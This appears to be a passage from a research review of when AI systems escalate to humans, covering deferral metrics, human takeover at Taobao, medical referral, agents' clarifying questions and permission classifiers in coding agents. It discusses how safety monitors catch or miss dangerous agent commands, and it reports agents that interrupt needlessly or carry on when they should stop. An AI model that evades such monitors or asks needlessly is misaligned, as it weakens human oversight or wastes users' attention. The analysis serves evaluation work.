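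Dividing the photographs by the true difference between the two error rates worked much better than dividing them by the predicted difference. Better predictions of who will err could therefore still improve the results a good deal. The test used diagnoses that doctors had already made, so it can't show whether doctors behave differently when a system sends them its doubtful cases.

### Comparing the reviewer with the system on the same case

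In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) analyze escalation like a medical treatment. Each case has two possible results, one if a human decides it and one if the system does. If a right decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the effect of escalating a case is the human's result minus the system's, which is 1, 0 or −1.

A doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it, so medical researchers see only one of the two results. Software can often do both, by answering a case and escalating it anyway. If the company records that answer, it can calculate the effect for every escalated case once it learns the truth. The average is

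effect per escalated case = reviewers' accuracy − system's accuracy on the same cases

For B this is 70% − 55%, or 15 percentage points. For D it is 27 points, and for G it is −1.

Researchers more often compare the accuracy of the whole system with the model's accuracy alone. Palomba and colleagues prove that this difference equals the effect per escalated case multiplied by the escalation rate. B escalates a tenth of the cases and gains 15 points of accuracy on them, which raises overall accuracy by 1.5 points, from 90% to 91.5%. The 15-point figure should be used to judge whether a review is worth its price. If an error costs $100, B's reviews are worth $15 each on average.

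The formula can also be used to work out the gain on reviewed cases from published totals. In the river study described earlier, escalating 44% of days to the more accurate simulated reviewers raised overall accuracy by 0.9 points, so accuracy on the reviewed days rose by only about 2 points.

Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral systems on one synthetic dataset and four real ones (photographs of everyday objects, galaxy images, tweets and chest X-rays). They highlighted the most accurate system for each dataset. On three datasets, the effect per case grew steadily as that system escalated fewer cases.

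| Effect per escalated case, in percentage points | Humans decide everything | Humans decide about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 9.5 | 41.7 |
| Object photographs | 1.9 | 26.5 |
| Tweets | 1.9 | 29.5 |

For the tweets, a gain of 29.5 points on the tenth of cases that were escalated adds about 3 points to overall accuracy, more than the 1.9 points gained by letting humans decide every case. The same is true of the object photographs. On the X-rays, the effect peaked at 20.9 points, when a fifth of the cases were escalated.

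On the galaxy images, humans did worse than the model when the system escalated more than 30% of cases. At 20% and 10% they did better, by 6.8 and 9.6 points, but neither difference was significant under a test made very strict to allow for 665 comparisons. The paper's conclusion that escalation would not improve on full automation here goes too far, because those settings escalated only about 400 and 200 test images, and a sample that small can easily miss a real gain.

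Knowing the effect for each case also lets one compare groups of people. On the X-rays, human review raised accuracy by up to 26.2 points for men, while the gain for women was smaller and not statistically significant. Palomba and colleagues infer that escalation helps men and not women, but fewer than 200 X-rays were escalated at that setting for both sexes together, so more data are needed to establish this.

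### When nobody knows what the system would have decided

Sometimes the system's answer to an escalated case is missing, which may be because the model is expensive to run or because its owner refuses to show an auditor answers it never acted on. A hospital that lets an AI make some of its diagnoses has the reverse problem, since it doesn't know what doctors would have decided in those cases.

Palomba and colleagues compare cases just above and just below the threshold, a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose a system escalates every case that scores below 0.90. The system is right on 90% of the cases scoring slightly above 0.90, and reviewers are right on 95% of those scoring slightly below. These cases are almost alike apart from who decided them, so reviewers raise accuracy by about 5 percentage points near the threshold. In practice, researchers fit a line to the accuracy on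 each side and measure the gap between the lines at the threshold, so that the estimate doesn't include the usual change in difficulty as scores rise.

The gap helps a team set its threshold. If only accuracy matters, the gap should be about zero at the best threshold, because a positive gap means the next case in line would also gain from review. If reviews cost money, the gap should equal g/L, the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, g/L is 5 points, so the threshold in this example is in the right place. A team that has reached its escalation budget should expect a larger gap.

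The method measures the effect of review only at the threshold. Reviewers might add 5 points there and 40 points on the most doubtful cases, or they might add nothing on the most doubtful cases because nobody can solve them.

It also assumes that the accuracy of the system and of the reviewers would each change smoothly across the threshold. A fraudster who learns the threshold and keeps payments just on the automated side would break this assumption. Reviewers might also break it by trying harder on cases they know were difficult for the system. Palomba and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling people that a model had deferred a case affected their accuracy.

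No data can prove the assumption, but three checks can expose a failure:

- a pile-up of cases on one side of the threshold;
- a jump at the threshold in something fixed beforehand, such as the customer's age;
- a similar jump in accuracy at a made-up threshold, where nothing changes hands.

The method worked on the synthetic data. The gap was −35.6 points when the system decided only 20% of cases, which meant it was escalating too many, and +48.5 points when it decided 60%. There was no clear gap at 40% to 50%, where overall accuracy peaked. On the real datasets, most estimates were too noisy to use. The largest real test set had about 5,000 cases, and only those near the threshold help much. A team with relatively few cases would do better to record the system's answers.

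Even a clear estimate may be hard to explain. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, describes a regression discontinuity study of risk scores in Wisconsin's public schools. The scores had small effects on students' success, but the data did not record what the schools then did for the students, so it remained unclear why the effects were small.

Another option is to escalate a random half of borderline cases and automate the rest. This needs no assumption about smoothness. Near a well-chosen threshold, escalating and automating are about equally good, so choosing between them at random does little harm. Palomba and colleagues consider random escalation impractical, and for dangerous cases they are surely right.

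All of these methods need a correct answer that doesn't come from the reviewer. If a log records the reviewer's decision as the correct answer, every reviewer will appear to be perfect. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* assumes that experts always answer correctly, so its algorithm can't detect an expert who is worse than the language model.

### When one review affects another

The framework of Palomba and colleagues assumes that how one case is handled does not affect the result of another. A shared queue violates this assumption, because each escalation delays the cases behind it and may make reviewers hurry.

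Comparing reviewers with the system at the threshold gives the value of a review at the present workload, which a new threshold would change. In the earlier example, reviewers' accuracy falls from 95% to 85% when their daily cases double from 100 to 200. The system alone is right on 80% of the second hundred, so reviewers would appear 15 points better in the comparison, and escalating those cases too would seem worthwhile. Doing so would prevent fewer errors overall, because reviewers would be less accurate on all 200 cases.

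To measure the full effect, a company can randomise whole days or whole teams between two thresholds, so that the result includes delays and fatigue. This makes the experiment much smaller, since 10,000 cases spread over 20 days give only 20 independent units.

### Choosing which reviewer gets the case

Reviewers also differ from one another, so a system may gain by choosing who gets each case. Alves and colleagues tested this in fraud review with their method DeCCaF, using a million artificial bank account applications modelled on real ones. A filter flagged suspicious applications, and nine analysts and a classifier each received about a tenth of them.

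DeCCaF predicts how likely each analyst is to be right about each application, then looks for the assignment that maximizes the expected number of correct decisions within everyone's capacity. The simplest baseline assigned applications at random within the same capacities. Both methods therefore used the analysts to the same extent, which makes this a matched comparison.

The table gives the average cost per 100 flagged applications, where a missed fraud costs 1. The first column is the share of legitimate applicants that the filter flagged.

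| Wrongly flagged | Cost of rejecting a legitimate applicant | Classifier alone | Random assignment | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.011 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.011 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 4.85 |

In the second row, assigning applications to analysts at random saves 0.58 compared with the classifier, and assigning them well saves another 0.6. In the first row, nearly all the saving comes from using analysts at all. DeCCaF beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 test runs there, and a rival learned method, at 0.84, did worse than random assignment.

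The likely reason is that DeCCaF couldn't tell which analyst would be right. With rejections weighted this lightly, its predictions ranked the analysts' decisions worse than guessing would. The predictions were just as unhelpful in the fourth row, but DeCCaF still cut the cost there from 0.87 to 0.74, presumably by choosing well which applications to leave to the classifier.

Alves and colleagues simulated all nine analysts. They made each analyst's chance of error depend on the details of the application, which is more realistic than a constant error rate. But they also designed the analysts to cost less, on average, than rejecting every flagged application. In the first row, the classifier alone costs exactly as much as rejecting everything, so the analysts' advantage over it was built into the simulation. The experiment is evidence about how to assign cases, but it can't show that fraud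 analysts help.

Later work uses answers from real people. In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) report that assigning tasks by type beat assigning them at random, for human annotators as well as AI models. Each person or model had a fixed share of the tasks, so the comparison was again at equal volume. Their method learns as it assigns tasks, but it assumes that the correct answer becomes known after every decision.

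The choice of which tasks go to the human matters when the human's advantage over the model varies between tasks. Suppose a human can take 30% of the tasks, and is 20 points more accurate than the model on one 30% of them and 10 points less accurate on the rest. Random assignment gives the model 70% of the tasks that suit the human, which lowers overall accuracy by 0.7 × 0.3 × 20 = 4.2 points. It also gives the human 30% of the tasks that suit the model, which lowers it by another 0.3 × 0.7 × 10 = 2.1 points. Choosing well therefore gains 6.3 points over random assignment. If the human were better by the same margin on every task, choosing well would gain nothing.

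### Taking over from an AI at Taobao

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report a randomised trial with real reviewers at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 customer-service workers supervised an AI agent that answered standard inquiries, and they handled their other chats as usual. Another 345 workers handled all their chats themselves.

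Workers took over from the AI in 65% of the 11,069 chats it handled. Monitoring software escalated some of these because the problem was beyond the AI's abilities and others because the customer seemed frustrated. Workers decided to step in on the rest. Wang and colleagues matched each chat with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled from start to finish.

| | Share of AI chats | Duration | Customers returning within a week | Rating (1 to 5) |
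|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated, technical problem | 44% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Escalated, frustrated customer | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 35% | −48% | no clear change | −0.86 |

(The paper reads its logarithmic estimates of duration directly as percentages, which turns the 48% saving into 64.6%. The durations above are converted properly.)

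For technical problems, starting with the AI and then switching to a human worked about as well as using a human throughout, but took longer. With frustrated customers, it worked much worse. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, who co-wrote the study, concludes in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that switching to a human may not work at all once a customer is very unhappy. She attributes this partly to workers putting in less effort because they expect to fail. After taking over from the AI, workers sent an average of 8.9 messages in chats with frustrated customers, compared with 10.0 in chats about technical problems.

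The comparison can't show that the rescue failed. The second row contains only customers who became frustrated, while the matched chats include many who didn't. Ratings in that row would be low even if every worker had rescued the chat as well as possible. The lower effort is also hard to interpret, because these escalations came later in the chat, when there may have been less left to do. Measuring the effect of the rescue would require leaving a random subset of frustrated customers with the AI, or escalating some of them earlier.

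The last row suggests that ratings alone can mislead. Customers whose chats stayed with the AI rated the service 0.86 points lower, but they were no more likely to return with the same problem. They may simply have disliked talking to an AI.

The trial did not hold the amount of human work equal, because people handled every chat in the control group, and it tested only one escalation policy. It is much stronger evidence about the arrangement as a whole. Because Alibaba randomised workers rather than chats, the results include the effects of one chat on another. Ratings rose by 0.09 points for chats that the AI never handled, apparently because supervisors switched away from them less often. Across all chats, average duration fell by about 3%, with no clear change in ratings or repeat contacts.

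A field experiment in child protection also shows why it helps to know what the algorithm would have done. In *Better Together?* (2025), staff decided which reports to investigate, with or without an algorithm's advice. Without the advice, they investigated reports about Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than reports about other children. Disparities were smaller among staff who saw the advice, and smaller than if the algorithm's decisions had been followed alone. Following the algorithm alone would also have meant investigating some groups more often, so this comparison doesn't hold the number of investigations equal either.

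### Referral to doctors

Medical studies of referral often measure the AI and leave out the doctor who decides the referred cases. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, compared one model with a pair of models on 917 images of cervical cells. The single model would have had to refer about 82% of the images to avoid any automated errors, and the pair about 27%. The comparison covered the whole range of referral rates, so it accounts for differences in how many images each method refers. But no doctor looked at the referred images. The set also contained nearly three quarters abnormal images, whereas most slides in real screening are normal.

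Studies that refer very different shares of cases to humans aren't comparable. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reviews larger studies in which the AI handled between 15.0% and 99.8% of X-rays without a radiologist, with an average of 42.3%. In a study of more than half a million X-rays, it handled 54.8%. The AI detected 97.8% of abnormal X-rays on average, compared with 53.6% to 95.5% for radiologists. These detection rates describe the AI and the radiologists separately, so they don't show how accurate the final diagnoses were after referral.

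In breast screening, the amount of human work per case varies as well. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* covers designs in which the AI clears the lowest-risk 20% to 70% of mammograms. In one design, one radiologist reads each remaining mammogram, and in another, two do. Two programmes could therefore send the same share of mammograms to radiologists while one requires twice as many readings as the other.

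The prospective study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* comes closer to answering the question. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If either found it suspicious, it went to a consensus meeting. The AI then added any other mammograms that received its highest risk score. Because the radiologists' readings are on record, the researchers know which women's mammograms reached the meeting only because of the AI, and can count the cancers found in those women.

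The AI can only add cases to the meeting, so a higher detection rate comes with more work for the doctors. To separate the effect of the AI's choices from that of the extra discussion, the study would need a comparison group in which the meeting discussed as many extra mammograms, chosen either at random or because the radiologists were unsure about them. The study also counts a case as negative if nobody recommended further tests, so a cancer that both the radiologists and the AI missed would not be counted as an error.

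## How well do AI agents decide when to ask?

AI agents differ widely in how well they decide when to ask. Most tend either to interrupt people too often or to carry on when they should have stopped. The best agents gain several times as much from a question as the others do.

An agent's questions differ from most of the escalations described so far because the user often knows something the agent can't find out. An agent may be better than its user at every step of booking a trip and still need to ask which flight the user prefers.

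### What a question costs the user

Counting an agent's questions treats them all alike. Asking a customer to confirm the only order on the account counts the same as asking whether they would accept a replacement, even though only the customer can answer the second question.

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, therefore charge more for questions that are hard to read or not worth asking. The cost of one question is

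1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

where r is its readability, from 0 to 20, and v is its value, from 0 to 10. The user-attention cost of a conversation is the sum over all its questions. A question with a readability of 16 and a value of 8 costs 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units, and no question costs less than 1 or more than 3.

A language model gives both scores. It rates a question as valuable only if the conversation doesn't already contain the answer, the agent's tools can't find it, the task needs it and the user can supply it. Its input includes the conversation up to the question but not the reply or how the task ended, so a sensible question doesn't lose points because the answer was unhelpful.

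To check the measure, two annotators read 60 pairs of conversations in which the agents had asked the same number of questions. Excluding ties, they found the conversation that scored worse on the measure more tiring in 75% of their answers. The value score alone matched 73.6% of their answers, while the number of words in the questions matched 56.7%, little better than chance. Pointless questions seem to tire people more than long ones do.

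This evidence is modest because Zhang and colleagues picked pairs whose costs differed by at least half a unit, which makes agreement easier, and because the annotators read transcripts instead of dealing with the agents themselves. But the number of questions alone matched the annotators' judgments less well. When one conversation had more questions than the other, the annotators found it more tiring overall in only 62.5% of their answers.

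### What a few questions buy

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on 382 customer-service tasks in four domains: retail, airline and telecom support, and online shopping. Another language model played the customer. It opened with a broad request and gave details only when the agent asked for them. The agents either could ask as many questions as they wanted or were limited to one, two or three. Exchanges that the company's rules require, such as identity checks, didn't count towards the limit.

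| Limit | Questions asked | Attention cost saved | Reward | Share of total reward | Share of the gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 100% | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.84 | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 1.45 | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 1.90 | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 2.84 | 0% | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |

(Reward is the average task score out of 100.)

Agents limited to one to three questions kept 86–94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions, but agents that asked nothing still kept 72%, because many tasks don't depend on a question. The last column leaves out the reward that agents earn without asking. Unlimited questions added 14.0 points, and a single question added 6.9 of those, or 49%. This is the fairer figure for judging a limit on questions, because a limit can only reduce the reward that questions add. It could still change,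 because nobody tuned the agents to work without questions, and agents that did better without asking would have less to gain from it.

The limit of three questions lowers the score by 2.8 points and the cost by about 1.6 units. The questions it removes therefore added about 1.8 points per unit of cost, compared with 3.9 for those that remain. The limit benefits only users who would give up more than about 1.8 points to avoid one unit of cost.

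The savings are smaller if the required exchanges count too. Without a limit, there were about 3.4 of these per conversation, outnumbering the optional questions. If each counts as one unit, a limit of one question saves 38% instead of 73%.

Telling the agents to ask sparingly, without setting a limit, reduced the cost of questions by only 16%. In the shopping tasks, a stated limit of three questions raised that cost by 10%. The likely reason is that the prompt told the agents how many questions they had, since a cap by itself can't cause extra questions.

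The right limit also depends on the task. A limit of one question kept 93% of the gain in online shopping, where an agent can ask about size, colour and price in a single message, but only 20–35% in the other domains.

### The same number of questions, very different results

On telecom tasks without a limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points over not asking. GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 questions and gained 31.9 points, or about 20 points per question, compared with about one for GPT-4.1.

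When agents ask different numbers of questions, comparing their gains per question can favor the one that asks fewer, because the first questions are usually the most useful. The tests with a limit of one question avoid this problem. Averaged over the four domains, both models used about 1.3 units of user attention in these tests, but GPT-6-Astra still gained about 15 points and GPT-4.1 about 2.

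Even at equal cost, the gain depends on how well an agent uses the answers as well as how well it asks, and GPT-6-Astra is a stronger model. On telecom tasks, it did better without asking anything than GPT-4.1 did with unlimited questions. General ability doesn't fully explain the gain, though, since Grok-4.3 had the second-highest reward without questions but ranked sixth of eight in reward gained per unit of cost. The low count for GPT-6-Astra also understates the user's work, because the rules exempt nearly 12 further messages that it exchanged per telecom conversation.

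The agents that ask best should be allowed the most questions. If a unit of attention is worth three points of reward, GPT-6-Astra does best with a limit of three questions, Grok-4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B with two, and the other five models with one. Setting a separate limit for each model adds 0.9 points over the best single limit for all eight, after subtracting the value of the attention used. Zhang and colleagues chose these limits and measured the gain on the same tasks, so the gain on new tasks is probably smaller.

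Comparing methods at the same number of questions also showed that one rule for deciding when to ask worked badly. The rule listed what the user might mean, estimated how much an answer would narrow this down, and allowed the question if the estimate was high enough. In tests of three GPT models under the same limits, agents with the rule asked as often as agents without it (2.14 questions in both cases at a limit of three) but scored 4.6 points lower. In an earlier run, the rule's estimates for the questions it allowed did not correlate with the judge's scores for the value of those questions. Zhang and colleagues had adapted the rule from other work, so these results may not apply to the original.

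Another method has the agent check each planned question against a record of what the user has already said, then ask, improve or drop it. At the same question limits, the check reduced the demand on the user's attention by 12.7% and reward by 0.8 points. To find out whether the agent chose better or only asked less, Zhang and colleagues compared it with an ordinary agent, mixing that agent's limits until both demanded the same attention on average. For example, an ordinary agent limited to one question in half its conversations and two in the rest asks about 1.15 questions on average. At equal demand, the difference in reward was 0.2 points, well within chance. An ordinary agent with a tighter limit would therefore have saved as much attention without losing more reward.

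### Questions the agent should have asked

When agents asked equal numbers of questions, the questions from agents that checked them scored 1.8 points higher for value on a 100-point scale. But the value score covers only the questions an agent asks, so an agent that asks one excellent question and misses five others gets a high score.

Each shopping task has a known list of about seven requirements that the agent isn't given, so the share it learns can be measured. Even with unlimited questions, agents learned only 31% of the requirements. With limits of one to three questions, ordinary agents learned 28.3%, while agents that checked their questions learned 22.6%. Part of this gap arose because the checking agents asked fewer questions, but they still learned 2.9 percentage points less when the number of questions was equal.

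The check wrongly treated options on a product page as the shopper's preferences, so an agent that could see which waist sizes were in stock might not ask which size the shopper wanted. Zhang and colleagues changed the rule so that an agent could drop a question only for a stated reason, such as an earlier reply that answered it. With three GPT models, the share of requirements that agents learned rose from 27.9% to 33.2%, and reward rose from 40.0 to 45.2.

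They found the fault by reading test conversations, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated. The new rule also seemed to lower reward on retail tasks during development, and they used it only for shopping. A report on the value of an agent's questions should therefore include the share of needed questions that the agent missed, as Trinh and colleagues' Ask-F1 does.

All these results depend on how forthcoming the simulated customers are. In a smaller test that allowed one question, checking questions raised GPT-6-Astra's reward by 11.7 points when customers revealed only what the model asked about, but lowered it by 2.5 points under the original customer instructions. Nobody knows which kind of customer is more realistic.

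### Too little help and too much

A larger budget helps only if the agent spends it on the right cases. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a price list and a budget for each task. A keyword search costs 18 units, a deep-research tool costs 260, and calling a human costs 520. The tasks discussed below need the research tool, not a person.

In 115 tasks, the sources that took fewer units lacked the answer, and the agent needed deep research, which took about 322 units in total. GPT-5.4 had budgets of 202, 370 and 644 units. It used deep research in none of the tasks with 202 units, which was too few, in one with 370 and in three with 644. It used no tools in 64–79% of its attempts, so the number of units required was probably not the main obstacle.

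Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes made the opposite mistake, buying more help than it needed. On 72 tasks that a cheap search could solve, it bought deep research in 1.4% of cases at the two smaller budgets and 19.4% at the largest. Each agent attempted each task only once per budget, but GPT-5.4 failed to buy needed help far too consistently for chance to explain.

Wu and colleagues also show how an average can reward a one-sided policy. A script that always bought the expensive help succeeded on 76% of the 304 tasks, mostly because more of them came from groups where its spending fitted the budget. On the groups that called for thrift, it succeeded on 12%. They therefore report the worse of the two group results alongside the average. (The script had access to the answers, so its score isn't comparable with an agent's.)

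The robotics benchmark *EmbodiSafety* found both mistakes too. Training a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to call a human when necessary also made it call one needlessly. The detailed counts help show whether the model learned to choose better or only to call a human more often.

| | Handed over, human needed | Handed over, recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23 of 53 | 7 of 99 |
| After training | 50 of 53 | 55 of 99 |

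If the untrained model had handed over a random 52% of its remaining cases, it would have handed over 55 recoverable cases, the same number as the trained model, but only about 39 of those that needed a human. The trained model handed over 50 of those, so it did better than random extra handovers would have. This doesn't prove that it got better at telling the cases apart, because, like method C earlier, it may rank cases as before and use a different cut-off.

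Some of the handovers that the benchmark counts as premature may have been wise. A case counts as recoverable if a robot could fix the problem, even if the model being tested doesn't know how. The trained model gave a fully correct response, including the right next action, in only 2% of the recoverable cases, compared with 47.5% for Claude-Opus-5.5. Under the rule that compares the system's chance of being right with the reviewer's, a model that nearly always gets recoveries wrong should ask a human.

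### Controlling both mistakes with one threshold

Safety Sentry, the guard model that Chen and colleagues trained, gives a probability to each of its three choices: execute, ask or refuse. If refusing is the most likely choice, it refuses. Otherwise it calculates

q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

and executes the action if q is at least as high as a threshold τ. For example, with probabilities of 0.55 for executing, 0.35 for asking and 0.10 for refusing, q is 0.61. The guard executes the action if τ is 0.50 and asks if τ is 0.68. Changing τ never turns a refusal into an execution, so an operator can reduce the number of questions without weakening the refusals.

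With τ at 0.68, the guard asked about 5.05% of the actions it should have executed and executed 4.96% of those it should have asked about. Chen and colleagues chose 0.68 because it gave the lowest sum of the two rates on the test set. Choosing τ this way normally makes a result look too good, but it made little difference here. When they chose τ on other data in a separate run, they got 0.65, and the rates on the test set were 4.63% and 5.12%.

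The closed models in the comparison have no threshold to adjust, so each has only one pair of error rates. This is the matching problem described earlier for yes-or-no systems. Chen and colleagues could still make the comparison because, for each of the 18 rival models, some value of τ gave Safety Sentry a lower rate of both mistakes.

Much of that lead probably comes from the guard having been trained, unlike the other models, on examples labelled under the same scheme as the test. On an email service that Chen and colleagues had left out of the training data, the guard's lead in accuracy over Claude-Opus-4.7 shrank from 18 percentage points to 4.5. The guard asked needlessly more often than Claude (16.5% against 11.5%) but missed fewer cases that called for a question (7.7% against 20.5%).

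The best threshold also differed between services, at 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database tool and 0.38 for a ticketing system. Chen and colleagues interpret this as riskier services needing more caution. Their criterion can't show that, because it minimises the sum of the two error rates and so gives a needless question the same weight as an unapproved action in every service.

If the score were calibrated, the threshold that minimises this sum would equal the share of actions, leaving out refusals, that should be executed. The three thresholds may therefore differ because the services have different mixes of actions, or because the score is biased differently in each. They may also differ partly by chance, since the test set has only 688 actions from eight services. An operator who wants extra caution with passwords would still have to decide how much worse an unapproved change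 is than an extra question.

Error rates near 5% can also mean many needless questions in practice. About a third of the actions in the test set called for a question. If only 30 of every 1,000 actions did in ordinary use, the guard would ask at most 29 useful questions and about 49 needless ones over the other 970 actions, so well over half of its questions would be needless.

### Permission prompts in coding agents

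Coding agents ask for permission more often than almost any other kind of agent. Anthropic's Claude Code asked by default before running a command or changing a file (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). Users approved 93% of these requests in figures from March 2026 (Doolpa, *Anthropic Launches Claude Code Auto Mode*, 2026) and 97% by August (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

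A high approval rate could mean that users have stopped reading, but careful users would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Testing whether users notice harmful commands requires showing them some that are known to be dangerous.

The developer site Hyrax describes a test in which people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier stopped 937 of them (89%). The share people stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

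Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual requests with little scrutiny. That may be right, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with than a single command does.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default on most of its individual and team plans, under the name auto mode. The classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the user gets a prompt if Claude keeps attempting blocked actions, and the classifier can miss risky actions and block harmless ones. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer's team found a blocked action in roughly 10% of its session transcripts, counting both useful and needless blocks.

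Anthropic writes that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The two differ in how often they prompt the user, because manual review requests approval for command after command and auto mode rarely does. The comparison is still useful for choosing between the two products, provided it includes how often each one stops harmless commands, since a classifier that blocked everything would stop all 1,053 dangerous commands.

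But it can't show how well people would do with fewer, better-chosen prompts. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 commands in a session, 10 of them dangerous. If the user sees a prompt for every command and the rates above apply, the user stops 0.6 dangerous commands on average. If a classifier instead chooses 50 commands to ask about, including 9 of the dangerous ones, the user stops about 1.5, more than twice as many with a twentieth of the prompts. Blocking those 50 commands without asking would stop all 9 dangerous ones, but also 41 harmless ones.

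A matched test would give every method the same number of prompts per session, for example 20, and let each choose which commands to ask about. It would then count the dangerous commands that still ran and the harmless ones that didn't.
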